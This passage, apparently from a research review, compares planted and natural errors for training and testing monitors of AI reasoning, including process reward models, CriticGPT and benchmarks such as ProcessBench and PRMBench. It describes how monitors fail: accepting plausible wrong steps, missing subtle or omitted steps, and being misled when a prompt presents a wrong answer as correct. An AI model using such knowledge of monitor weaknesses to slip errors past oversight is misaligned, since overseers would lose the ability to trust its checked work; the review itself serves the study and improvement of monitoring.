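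| Record a rationale for each wrong option | Contractors explained each bug | Experts located or described most errors |
| Check the key | A second reviewer checked some of the work | Experts reviewed solutions and set unreliable ones aside |
| Check for giveaway cues | Classifiers tried to recognise edited code | None reported |
| Run a pilot | A critic had to miss the bug at least once in three tries | A model had to miss the bugs in Python650 |
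| Compute statistics for each option | None reported | None reported |

The contractors' rationales differ from a test developer's. A test developer who offers 3.2 as a wrong answer to 5(2x + 3) = 35 records the faulty rule that leads to it. The contractor in OpenAI's example recorded that the code makes several references to one list, which explains what is wrong with the code but not why a programmer would write it that way. Without knowing the misunderstanding behind an error, researchers can't easily find other problems where it would cause one.

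OpenAI's raters had already explained what was wrong with many ChatGPT answers. The researchers could have sorted those errors by type and asked contractors to plant each type about as often as ChatGPT produced it. The planted bugs would then have been more typical of ChatGPT's errors, at least the ones that raters notice.

A solution with a planted error may also contain other errors. The figure that illustrates OpenAI's procedure includes a second function that is supposed to reverse a list but, as printed, removes the last item and leaves the others in order. This may be a typo in the figure, but ChatGPT's answers contained many natural bugs, and a contractor adding a bug could easily overlook one that was already there. A critic that reported the overlooked bug would be right, but the contractor's explanation wouldn't support its claim.

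The cue check matters for *FindTheFlaws* because experts rewrote so many of the flawed science solutions, and the writing in these may differ from that in the correct ones. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes a suitable method, developed for questions about images. The method is to divide a test into five parts, train a classifier on four of them with the images removed, and test it on the fifth, repeating until each part has been used for testing. If the classifier does well, the questions contain clues that make the images unnecessary. For written solutions, a classifier could receive only features such as length and vocabulary. If it could still pick out the flawed solutions, a monitor could also do so from those features alone.

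Recchia and colleagues released their full evaluation results, so it would be easy to start computing statistics for each error. Researchers could count how many of the eight models found each flaw and check whether those models were generally the stronger ones. A flaw that weak models find more often than strong ones may be mislabeled, just as an answer key with negative discrimination is often wrong. Eight models are far too few for precise estimates, but researchers at Stanford AI Lab have applied the same idea to ordinary benchmarks, using statistics on many models' right and wrong answers to find invalid questions. Different statistics picked out different invalid questions.

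### What selecting for subtle errors costs

According to Recchia and colleagues, the flaws in *FindTheFlaws* were largely designed to be hard to detect. This is reasonable for a test, since errors that a monitor always finds are of little use for training it or for learning about it. But keeping the errors that a model misses also changes which kinds of error the sample contains.

In an invented example, contractors make 100 edits to code, and each edit has to pass OpenAI's one-in-three rule.

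| Type of edit | Edits made | Chance that the critic misses it on one try | Edits that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common bug | 75 | 10% | 20 |
| Unusual bug | 20 | 60% | 19 |
| Harmless change recorded as a bug | 5 | 100% | 5 |

Common bugs fall from 75% of the edits to less than half. Harmless changes rise from 5% to 11%, because a critic that works properly never reports them. Test developers guard against a similar problem by rejecting distractors that fool too many strong test takers. The one-in-three rule has no such upper limit, so the labels also need a careful check.

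McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT's improvement over ChatGPT from reinforcement learning was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones. CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs. The planted bugs were unrepresentative of the errors users would meet, possibly because of the one-in-three rule, the contractors' own choice of bugs, or both.

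An error that one critic misses may be obvious to another. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) shows this for multiple-choice questions about law. The developers filtered the questions until Claude Haiku 4.5, seeing only the options, chose the right one 20% of the time. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 52% of the same questions right from the options alone. The filter had removed the clues that Haiku used but left others in place.

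Filtering can also distort comparisons between models. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which researchers removed the questions that a chosen model found easy. The remaining questions were harder for every model, but the ranking depended on which model was the filter, and a model ranked lower when the filter was its own base version. If researchers select errors because critic A misses them and then compare critics A and B, A starts at a disadvantage. Replacing the critic during data collection, as OpenAI did, spreads the effect over several models. Keeping a random sample of errors from before filtering would let researchers measure the effect.

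Errors can be subtle without anyone planting them. In another OpenAI experiment, researchers had ChatGPT attempt difficult programming-competition problems many times and used automated tests to separate working programs from failing ones. They then gave contractors one of each and 20 minutes to decide which was correct. On the hardest problems the contractors struggled, and the critics gave them no significant help. Collecting these natural errors took a great deal of computing, and the tests showed only that a program failed, without identifying the faulty line.

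## Training error detectors on planted errors

CriticGPT learned to find natural bugs partly by training on planted ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that training on planted errors transferred much less well to natural ones, even though the planted errors closely resembled the models' own. They wanted small language models to notice and fix mistakes in their own reasoning without reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute. They took the idea from self-driving cars. A car trained only on perfect driving never learns to return to the middle of the lane, so developers shift the camera's position during training and teach the car to steer back.

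### Building errors from a survey

The researchers chose four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudokus, two tasks in which a program can check every step. They first trained models on correct worked solutions and studied the mistakes these models still made.

For multiplication, the survey led to six kinds of planted error. Five replace digits or add a random number to the result of a step. The sixth is a carry error, in which a column that adds up to 9 becomes 10, or the reverse. One step of 1234 × 5678 adds 9,872 and 86,380 to get 96,252. The leftmost column adds up to 9, so the error generator can change it to 10, giving 106,252. In Sudoku, half the planted errors are illegal moves, and the other half fill a cell that still has several possible numbers.

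Wu and colleagues then trained each model on a mixture of solutions, 80% of them correct and 20% with one to four planted errors. After each error came the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. Ordinary training on this text would also teach the model to make the errors, so the researchers masked them out of the loss:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Here $w_t$ is the t-th token (a word or part of a word), and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to it given everything before it. The mask $m_t$ is 0 for tokens in a planted error and 1 for all others. The error stays in the model's context, so the model learns to respond to it but isn't trained to produce it.

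To check the generator, the researchers collected natural errors in multiplication and, for each one, drew 10,000 planted errors at the same step. The exact wrong line appeared at least once for 95% to 99% of the natural errors, depending on the model. One match in 10,000 draws is a lenient standard, but for 70% of the errors made by Qwen, one of the three models, the generator gave the exact wrong line a probability above 15%.

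### From planted to natural errors

In the main test, the researchers cut off a solution right after its first error and had the trained model continue it. The natural errors came from a version of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
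| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The share of errors that the model went on to correct fell even in the mildest case, from 99% to 40% for Qwen on multiplication. Training on planted errors raised accuracy on whole multiplication problems by less than five percentage points. On Sudoku it added about ten points for Qwen and Llama and nothing for Gemma.

Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on context in a way that planted errors do not. The generator inserts errors at random places, so most of them probably fall on steps the model would have got right. A model could then do well in training by flagging any line it would not have written. This shortcut would fail on natural errors, because the model assigns high probability to those wrong lines.

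The researchers did not test for such a shortcut, but the models' failed corrections are consistent with it. After writing "Ah! I made a mistake", a model often repeated the same wrong line, though the rate is unclear. The paper reports that Qwen did this in 25% of its failed corrections in multiplication. It also reports that models almost always did this when they recognised an error without fixing it, which is hard to reconcile with the 25% figure because such cases made up about 63% of Qwen's failures.

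### Other explanations for the failure

Checking a multiplication step may be as hard as doing it, so a model that gets a step wrong may have little chance of noticing. The researchers added Sudoku to test this, since checking a move only requires comparing it with the numbers already on the board. Qwen's drop in recognition was even larger on Sudoku, so the difficulty of checking cannot fully explain the drop.

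The generator might also have missed some kinds of error. The coverage figures make this unlikely for multiplication, but Wu and colleagues published none for Sudoku, which had the worst result. Changing the training and sampling settings made little difference in multiplication. More elaborate ways of choosing where to plant errors didn't help either. This counts somewhat against the context explanation, although they don't say whether any of these methods targeted the steps that models find hard.

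A direct test would be to train the models on natural errors and see whether recognition improves. A program could label those errors in both tasks, but the researchers did not try this because it was too similar to the reinforcement learning they wanted to avoid. They did try prompting language models to plant more realistic errors. These models often made errors that looked unnatural or flagged the mistake as they made it, much as Yang and Li's models wrote "I'm not sure".

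The three models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may generalise better. They also had to correct themselves in the middle of a solution. A separate monitor need not share the reasoner's tendencies, so it may detect errors that the reasoner would miss. The experiment therefore raises the most concern about monitors built from the same model as the reasoner they check.

### Planted faults in software repairs

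Planted errors transferred much better in a study of software repair. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to fix bugs and to write a test for each fix. A program and a second language model made faulty variants of the fixes, and the first model earned rewards for tests that rejected them. The table shows the share of faulty fixes that the trained model's tests rejected.

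| Source of the faulty fix | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of planted fault | 72% | 91% |
| Unfamiliar kinds of planted fault | 64% | 84% |
| Faults planted by a generator not used in training | 58% | 79% |
| Natural faults from other AI systems | 51% | 74% |

Both the trained and untrained models did worse on natural faults than on familiar planted ones, so natural faults are probably harder to catch. Training added 19 percentage points on familiar faults and 23 on natural ones, so the benefit transferred in full. The tests still accepted 78% of correct fixes, so the model had not simply learned to reject everything.

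Several differences from the multiplication experiment could explain the better result. The model was about 20 to 30 times larger, and its rewards depended partly on rejecting its own failed fixes, which are natural errors. Tests also run the code, so they can expose faults the model would miss by reading it.

The kind of planted fault also mattered. When Mohsin and colleagues used only faults made by fixed rules, the model learned to catch every fault in the training problems but caught only 66% of newly generated faults. When they used faults from a strong language model, it mastered 88% of the training problems and caught 85% of new faults. A model trained on faults that follow a few simple rules seems to learn to detect those rules rather than faults in general.

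### Recomputing the steps after a planted error

Nobody can run a written argument as a program, so its labels depend on how carefully the error was planted. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start with a proof in formal logic that a program has verified, and then:

1. Corrupt one step with an error that suits the rule it uses.
2. Recompute every later step from the false conclusion.
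3. Check that the false conclusion cannot be derived from the steps before it, and discard the example if it can.
4. Translate the correct and faulty proofs into ordinary language, with the same names and background in both.

In an invented example, exactly one of Ana and Ben is on duty, exactly one of Ben and Cai is on duty, and Ana is on duty. So Ben is off duty and Cai is on duty. A common error in Chi and Wang's data is to treat "exactly one" as "both or neither", which puts Ben on duty. Recomputing the next step from that error puts Cai off duty.

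If the last line still put Cai on duty, it would contradict the line about Ben. A monitor could learn to detect such contradictions without learning what was wrong with the line about Ben. Recomputing the last line removes the contradiction and leaves a single mistake. The misconception solution to 5(2x + 3) = 35 also contains a single mistake, and its later steps follow from it.

The check in step 3 guards against recording harmless changes as errors, a risk with the bugs that OpenAI's contractors planted. It doesn't work for about a fifth of the 20,000 training examples, which have structural faults such as circular arguments, because the conclusions of those steps may be true. For these, the program checks the structure instead. About 6% of the examples only repeat an earlier step, and a monitor meant to find the first false step should not flag them.

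Chi and Wang trained two monitors on these proofs and had each pick the best of eight answers on seven logic benchmarks. Training raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 59.1% with Llama and from 56.7% to 61.5% with Qwen. For Llama, taking the most common of the eight answers may work as well as using the trained monitor. The paper gives an average of 57.4% for this method, but the method's scores on the seven benchmarks average 60.9%.

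The harder test was ProcessBench, in which a monitor must find the first error in a model-written mathematical solution or confirm that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a monitor that accepts every solution scores 0. Llama's score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. So some of what it learned from planted logic errors carried over to natural errors in mathematics, but the score remained low. More than half the planted errors involve confusing "and", "or" and "exactly one", a mistake that is probably not common in mathematical solutions.

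### Step labels from planning problems

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, also used a program to label steps, but did not plant errors in proofs. They generated about 15,000 planning puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi and Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. At each point on the best route to the goal, their program tried random moves and scored them:

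| Move | Score |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Has to be undone later | 0.5 |
| Allowed, but not on any shortest route | 0.75 |
| On a shortest route | 1 |

In Sokoban, for example, pushing a box into the wrong corner scores 0.25 because the player can never pull it out. Fixed templates turned the moves into sentences, producing almost a million steps labelled without human judgement.

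The researchers added these steps to existing training data. The next table shows F1 scores before and after the addition on ProcessBench and on MR-Ben, which covers mathematics and other subjects such as physics and medicine.

| Model and original training data | ProcessBench | MR-Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, human labels (PRM800K) | 60.6 → 62.9 | 30.9 → 36.8 |
| Llama, human labels (PRM800K) | 46.9 → 49.3 | 28.1 → 37.2 |
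| Qwen, labels guessed from completions (Math-Shepherd) | 30.4 → 44.0 | 8.2 → 22.5 |
| Strongest existing monitor of this size | 73.5 → 73.6 | 32.8 → 35.9 |

The gains were largest where the original labels were worst, and almost zero for the strongest monitor in mathematics. Scores fell slightly on Omni-MATH, one of the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, for both models trained on human labels. The additions also made the training sets larger, which may account for some of the improvement.

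Random moves are more like the random edit in the algebra example than like a misconception, yet training on them helped monitors find natural errors. Accurate labels may therefore matter more than realistic errors, at least in data that supplements more natural examples. Pisano and Navigli read 100 examples and report that the planning data mainly helped monitors notice invalid assumptions and unjustified constraints. They suggest that checking whether a move is allowed teaches a monitor to check whether a step's conditions hold. A pupil who misapplies a rule makes a similar mistake, using the rule where its conditions don't hold.

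### A monitor that needs no training

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built a monitor that reads a chain of thought as another model writes it and stops that model at the first faulty step. The monitor is a general-purpose model, normally Gemini 3 Flash, with a prompt that defines six types of error. The table compares how often this monitor and a process reward model trained for mathematics located the first faulty step.

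| Type of error | Prompted monitor | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the task | 92% | 78% |
| Logical fallacy | 77% | 58% |
| Calculation error | 95% | 84% |
| Going round in a loop | 97% | 92% |
| Drifting off the goal | 97% | 88% |
| Concluding without reasoning | 94% | 46% |

The monitor also raised few false alarms, flagging 2% of the correct solutions from ProcessBench and 6% of those from another benchmark. Without definitions of the error types, overall accuracy fell from 92% to 59% with Gemini, but only from 90% to 89% with an open Qwen model.

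The overall accuracy of 92% probably overstates how well the monitor finds natural errors. Four of the six sources of test data were deliberate attacks on the reasoning model, and these produced most of the loops, drifting and unsupported conclusions. In the two sources of natural errors, annotators found mainly logical fallacies and calculation errors. The 92% weights all six error types equally, whereas an even mix of fallacies and calculation errors would give 86%. Wang and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for natural errors. Fallacies, one of the most common natural types, were the hardest to locate.

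### Why process reward models accept plausible wrong steps

Process reward models often give high scores to wrong steps that look reasonable. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-crediting. On PRMBench, a test of step-by-step judgements, a leading model accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of wrong ones.

Part of the cause is that training data contains many more correct steps than wrong ones. In PRM800K, only 14% of the solutions are correct but 73% of the steps are, because a solution usually has several sound steps before its first error. Suppose that a monitor cannot tell the steps in some group apart, and that a share p of them are correct. It has to give them all the same score r, and its average loss is

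$$-p\log r-(1-p)\log(1-r)$$

This is smallest when r = p. With p = 0.73, the monitor gives every step in the group a score of 0.73. That is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the monitor accepts every step it cannot judge.

Labels guessed from completions make the problem worse because, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* explains, they reward a false step if the model later recovers from it. In an extreme case, the monitor that Pisano and Navigli trained on Math-Shepherd, which has such labels, confirmed 97% of the correct solutions on Omni-MATH but located the error in only 4% of the faulty ones.

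Accepting wrong answers does more lasting damage than rejecting right ones when a monitor chooses among many solutions. If a share p of the solutions are correct, and the monitor accepts all of these and a share α of the wrong ones, then an accepted solution is correct with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}$$

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.5, this is 46%, and generating more solutions doesn't raise it. A monitor that instead rejects some correct solutions but accepts no wrong ones will find a correct one, given enough attempts.

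### Choosing wrong steps for training

Agrawal and colleagues propose training on pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution, one correct and one wrong. Their loss for each pair is

$$-\log\sigma(r^{+}-r^{-})$$

where r⁺ is the score of the correct step and r⁻ is the score of the wrong one. It falls as the gap between the scores grows. After 5(2x + 3) = 35, a suitable pair would be 10x + 15 = 35 and 10x + 3 = 35. The two lines have the same style and differ by one misconception, so the monitor has to learn the algebra to separate them. Steps taken from unrelated problems would be too easy to reject, and the researchers warn that artificial edits can leave superficial traces for a monitor to exploit.

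To get more wrong steps without paying annotators, researchers took later steps from the same solution and presented them too early. In the algebra example, this could mean writing x = 2 straight after the original equation. The line is relevant and true but skips the working. A monitor trained on such pairs may learn to flag any reasoning that skips steps, which is a drawback if its job is to find false steps.

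The complete method reduced the share of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench from 69% to 47%, while the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4% to 13%. The new pairs and the new loss both mattered. Training on extra pairs with the usual loss still left 67% of wrong steps accepted, so a better balance of examples was not enough. The benefits were much smaller on the natural errors in ProcessBench. On problems from mathematical olympiads, the share of errors the monitor located rose from 54.6% to 58.5%, but the share of correct solutions it confirmed fell from 85.5% to 72.6%, and its F1 score fell from 66.7 to 64.8.

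The method also discards any pair in which the monitor initially scores the wrong step higher, because such pairs make training unstable. But these pairs may contain the subtle errors that the monitor should learn to detect. A person or a program could check their labels before discarding them.

Other researchers train a second model to produce subtle errors. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator learns to turn correct steps into wrong ones that the monitor misses, while the monitor learns to catch them. *SPC* (2025) describes a similar method that also checks the labels. A language model finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The pair enters the training data only if the model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. This excludes harmless changes,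 but also real errors that the model sometimes corrects. Neither method requires the errors to be ones a reasoner would make on its own.

Even natural errors can become outdated as reasoners improve. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a verifier that worked without reference answers. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them got stronger. Developers who train a monitor on one model's errors would therefore need to collect new errors when a stronger model replaces it.

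## Testing monitors on planted errors and on models' own errors

Developers who retrain a monitor also need to measure how many errors it still misses. They can test it on models' own errors or on planted ones, and the same monitors can rank differently on the two kinds of test. A monitor that checks answers well but reasoning badly can score too high on both.

### Two ways to build a test

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected natural errors by having twelve open models solve mathematics problems, from primary school to olympiad level. Three experts with doctoral-level training read each solution and marked the first false step, or recorded that there was none. If they disagreed, one or two more experts read the solution to see whether three would give the same label. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three experts agreed,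 and kept 3,400. The discarded solutions may well have contained many of the subtlest errors.

One test problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly subtracts 360 to get 208, but then uses the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and ends with n = 28 instead of 152. The rule is true for sine, so the model may have confused the two functions, as a pupil might.

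The experts did not sort errors into types, because Zheng and colleagues considered this intractable. ProcessBench therefore measures how often a monitor finds those twelve models' errors, but not which kinds it misses. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may make different errors.

Researchers who want to control the type of error usually plant it. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to include an error of a chosen type. The 6,216 cases include about 750 for each of eight error types, plus a small group of correct solutions that a monitor should accept. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and approved more than 92% of the changes.

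*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o in the same way to plant 20 types of error in 2,995 solutions. The types belong to six stages of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts or verifying a result. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed cases where the error looked implausible or was the wrong type.

These two tests can compare a monitor's performance on different types of error, but they don't show how often models make each type. The mix of error types in a test can reflect convenience. In the 77 proofs described in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), most of which have planted errors, logical gaps are the most common type because they were easier to control.

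The tests also define errors differently. PRMBench and Socratic-PRMBench both count redundant steps as errors, and models were especially poor at detecting them. In Socratic-PRMBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 on unsound final conclusions but 57 on summaries with an unnecessary conclusion added. Redundant steps can be true, like the repeated ones in Chi and Wang's data, so a monitor can score low on them without missing false steps.

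### Current scores

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on ProcessBench. With extended reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 84.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 81.0 and GPT-5.5 80.1. The best process reward model scored 78.3. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, scored 87.9 in Zheng and colleagues' original tests, so differences of a few points between papers may reflect prompts and settings more than ability.

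On PRMBench, random guessing scores 50 and people scored 83.8. In a November 2026 comparison by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, in *GPRM*, their own 14-billion-parameter monitor, which reads the rest of a solution before judging each step, scored highest at 74.6. When Li and colleagues ran tests on Socratic-PRMBench in 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest at 75.7, and the best process reward model scored 68.0.

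Zhang and colleagues list scores on both PRMBench and ProcessBench for several monitors:

| Monitor | PRMBench (planted errors) | ProcessBench (natural errors) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 68.8 | 87.9 |
| GPRM-14B | 74.6 | 75.8 |

o1-mini beat GPT-4o by two points on planted errors and by 26 on natural errors. GPRM-14B beat o1-mini on planted errors but lost to it on natural ones. Zhang and colleagues trained GPRM partly on planted errors of predefined types, which may have helped it on PRMBench. The table can't isolate the effect of planting because the two tests also use different scoring and different definitions of an error.

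### Planted and natural errors in the same task

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. Twelve models reviewed two flawed versions of each of 42 hardware designs. One version had a bug that a language model had made on its own, and the other had a small planted change, such as a flipped comparison. The models missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted one in 9 of 504. The planted bugs were probably easier to catch because each changed one visible symbol, whereas the natural bugs were in code that a model had generated to look right. The models wrongly rejected correct designs about equally often in both conditions, so the planted bugs understated only the risk of missed errors.

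Natural errors can be easier to find than planted ones. In *DataTrace* (2026), the best of three models located the cause of 43% of planted faults in data-processing systems and 70% of natural ones. The three models ranked in the same order on both. But there were only ten natural incidents, and they came from entirely different families of fault than the planted ones. A test on planted errors may therefore rank monitors correctly and still give a poor estimate of how many natural errors they will miss.

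*Mycelium* (2026), a review of tests for fabricated content, describes an approach between planting errors and collecting models' own, which it calls semi-natural. Researchers use errors that models make themselves, but set up conditions that make errors more likely. This could supply enough examples of rare errors without anyone inventing them, although the conditions would still affect which errors appear.

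### Which types of error are hard to detect

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted three types of error in models' reasoning about moral situations shown in pictures. An omission leaves out a necessary premise or step, a contradiction conflicts with another part of the reasoning, and a fabrication adds a detail that is not in the picture or text. Each of 800 people read one piece of reasoning and said whether it contained an error. Six models did the same task.

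| Planted error | People who reported an error | Range for the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Fabrication | 66% | 50–88% |

People also reported errors in 16% of the reasoning that had none. Omissions are probably harder to detect because the reader has to notice that something is missing. Some readers may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, in which case accepting the reasoning was not clearly a mistake.

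The models' difficulty with omissions depended heavily on the prompt. When asked generally to look for errors, they detected 31% of omissions. A prompt that listed the error types raised this to 79% without increasing false alarms. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised it to 90%, but the models then flagged half of the sound reasoning too.

Omissions were also the most common of the three types in reasoning that the models wrote without planted errors. The same weakness appears in mathematics. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examines 13 mistakes by an automatic proof checker. In ten of them, the checker accepted a solution that left out an important step.

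The type of error that monitors miss most also depends on the kind of monitor. Sun and colleagues had annotators mark the first false step and its type in models' own solutions to science and logic problems. The four best process reward models missed 67% of errors caused by false background knowledge, compared with 51% to 55% of factual, logical and calculation errors. General-purpose models missed fewer errors of every type, and on average they missed calculation errors most often, at 36%. Both kinds of monitor did much worse on these problems than in mathematics. Gemini 3.8 Flash had an average score of 64.4 across the nine subjects, and the best process reward model 37.4.

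### Physics solutions with no planted errors

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors check reasoning better when they know the correct answer. They used 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for AI systems. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions with no planted errors.

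They labelled each solution with whether its final answer was correct and which step, if any, was the first false one. They counted a false claim as an error even if the model later corrected it, but did not count missing justifications, some of which ProcessBench treats as errors.

Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237. GPT-5.5 then challenged those labels and added its own, and Claude gave a final verdict. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In the final labels, 130 solutions were clean, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but a false step.

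For solutions that both had labelled, the physicists and the AI models agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the answer was correct and 79.3% of the time on whether there was any error. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% expected by chance. In an earlier pilot, pairs of human annotators agreed on the exact step in 43% of cases, so people also had difficulty agreeing with each other.

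These figures come from a different task than the approval rates of over 90% for planted errors, which look much better. Song and colleagues' volunteers only had to confirm a change that someone had shown them, whereas the physicists had to find an error in a long argument that might not contain one.

### What monitors gained from a trusted answer

Eight monitors, from the fairly small Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, read the solutions under several conditions. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed solutions a monitor flags and the share of clean ones it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

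| What the monitor saw besides the solution | Balanced accuracy | First false step located exactly |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0.637 | 26% |
| An answer described as unverified | 0.712 | 29% |
| An answer described as correct | 0.796 | 38% |

The improvement came from solutions with wrong answers. The rate at which monitors flagged these rose by 30 percentage points when they had a trusted answer. For the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step, the rate fell by 8 points (95% confidence interval: −20 to +3). This sample is too small to establish that the trusted answer did harm, but it provides no evidence that the answer helped. The monitors' prompt included a warning that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

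A very simple rule does better than the average monitor. Suppose it flags a solution only when the final answer differs from the trusted one. It catches all 83 wrong answers, misses the other 24 flawed solutions and never flags a clean one, so its balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{83}{107}+\frac{130}{130}\right)=0.888$$

This rule doesn't read a single step of the reasoning.

Some monitors did well with no answer supplied. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 0.844, flagging 73% of flawed solutions and only 4% of clean ones. It may have checked the steps, compared the answers with its own, or both.

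Monitors did slightly worse when they had to judge each step before seeing the next. Their balanced accuracy averaged 0.614, and they located the first false step 20% of the time. A monitor meant to stop a model partway through its reasoning would work under similar conditions, with no final answer to check.

### Swapping the trusted answer

Solutions with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues ran a second experiment with seven of the monitors. They kept each solution the same and changed only the answer that the prompt described as correct. In the algebra example, they would show a monitor the solution that ends in x = 3.2, with a prompt that gives 3.2 as the correct answer.

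The researchers took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told monitors that each solution's answer was correct. Monitors flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor given no answer had located the first false step exactly. When told that the wrong answer was correct, the monitor accepted the solution in 98 of these cases, compared with two when given the true answer.

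The researchers then showed monitors 50 clean solutions alongside another model's wrong answer, which they presented as correct. Flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor flagged a step before the conclusion, even though the reference labels marked no step as false. Monitors apparently inferred from the mismatch between the answers that the solution had to contain an error, then picked a step to flag.

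Stronger monitors were also misled when the prompt presented a wrong answer as correct. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions when it was given no answer, but 19% when it was told the wrong answer was right. Relying on a given answer is reasonable if the answer is reliable, but test keys are often wrong. Of the 99 questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had official answers that were incorrect or physically defective. They corrected the ones they kept before testing the monitors, but a developer who skipped that review could unknowingly give monitors wrong answers, as in the swapped-answer experiment.

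### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Of the 24 solutions with correct answers, only two had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer. In eight others, the error was in an approach the model abandoned or a claim it later corrected. Seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had errors in calculation or algebra that didn't affect the result.

One of those two questions asked how many values in a theoretical spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of the values must be equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the model's count was still correct.

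Solutions with correct answers contained false steps more often in ProcessBench (521 of 1,700, or 31%) than in the physics study (24 of 154, or 16%). The ProcessBench rate was 3.5% for the easiest problems and 51.8% for the hardest set. Its higher overall rate may come from its older models or its broader definition of an error. ProcessBench also records whether each final answer is correct, so researchers could repeat the trusted-answer comparison on 521 solutions with correct answers and false steps instead of 24.

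The problem also occurs outside mathematics and physics. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) examines models that look for security flaws in code. Their reasoning contained errors at almost the same rate whether their verdicts were right or wrong.

### Planting errors that leave the answer correct

Distractor-style data has a built-in weakness here. A distractor has to differ from the key, so every faulty solution written to explain a distractor ends in a wrong answer. If a share s of the flawed solutions in a test end in the correct answer, the rule that only compares answers has a balanced accuracy of

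$$\frac{(1-s)+1}{2}=1-\frac{s}{2}$$

If all the flawed solutions are built from distractors, s is 0 and the rule gets a perfect score. In the part of *FindTheFlaws* where 4 of 95 flawed solutions had correct answers, the rule would score 0.98. If all the flawed solutions have correct answers, it scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

Withholding the answer from the monitor doesn't fully solve this, because a competent monitor can work it out. A test therefore needs to include flawed solutions that reach the correct answer, with separate results for them.

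Misconceptions can produce correct answers through flawed reasoning on carefully chosen problems, as in MalruleLib's absolute-value example. Another such problem is 5(2x + 3) = 5(x + 3). A pupil who multiplies only the first term in each bracket gets 10x + 3 = 5x + 3, which still gives the correct answer, x = 0, because the same mistake on both sides cancels out. One of the physics solutions also reached the correct answer because a wrong factor entered the calculation twice and cancelled.

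Another method is to ask a less precise question. If the original problem asked only whether x is greater than 1, the pupil who gets 3.2 would correctly answer yes. The answer depends on the false step in both bracket examples, but it did so in only two of the 24 physics solutions. Planting errors can therefore supply test cases where the answer depends on the false step, which natural data rarely contains.

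### Error categories that experts can agree on

Counting AI systems' typical misconceptions requires categories that experts apply consistently. In the physics team's pilot, annotators assigned each error to a category and rated how coherent the solution was. Two categories accounted for 74.5% of the choices, and 92.2% of the coherence ratings were the same. The team dropped both measures.

Heavy use of two categories doesn't prove that annotators disagreed, since the models may really have made mostly two kinds of error. But it makes simple agreement figures misleading. Two people who gave the usual coherence rating 92.2% of the time, completely at random, would agree in at least 0.922², or 85%, of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

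$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

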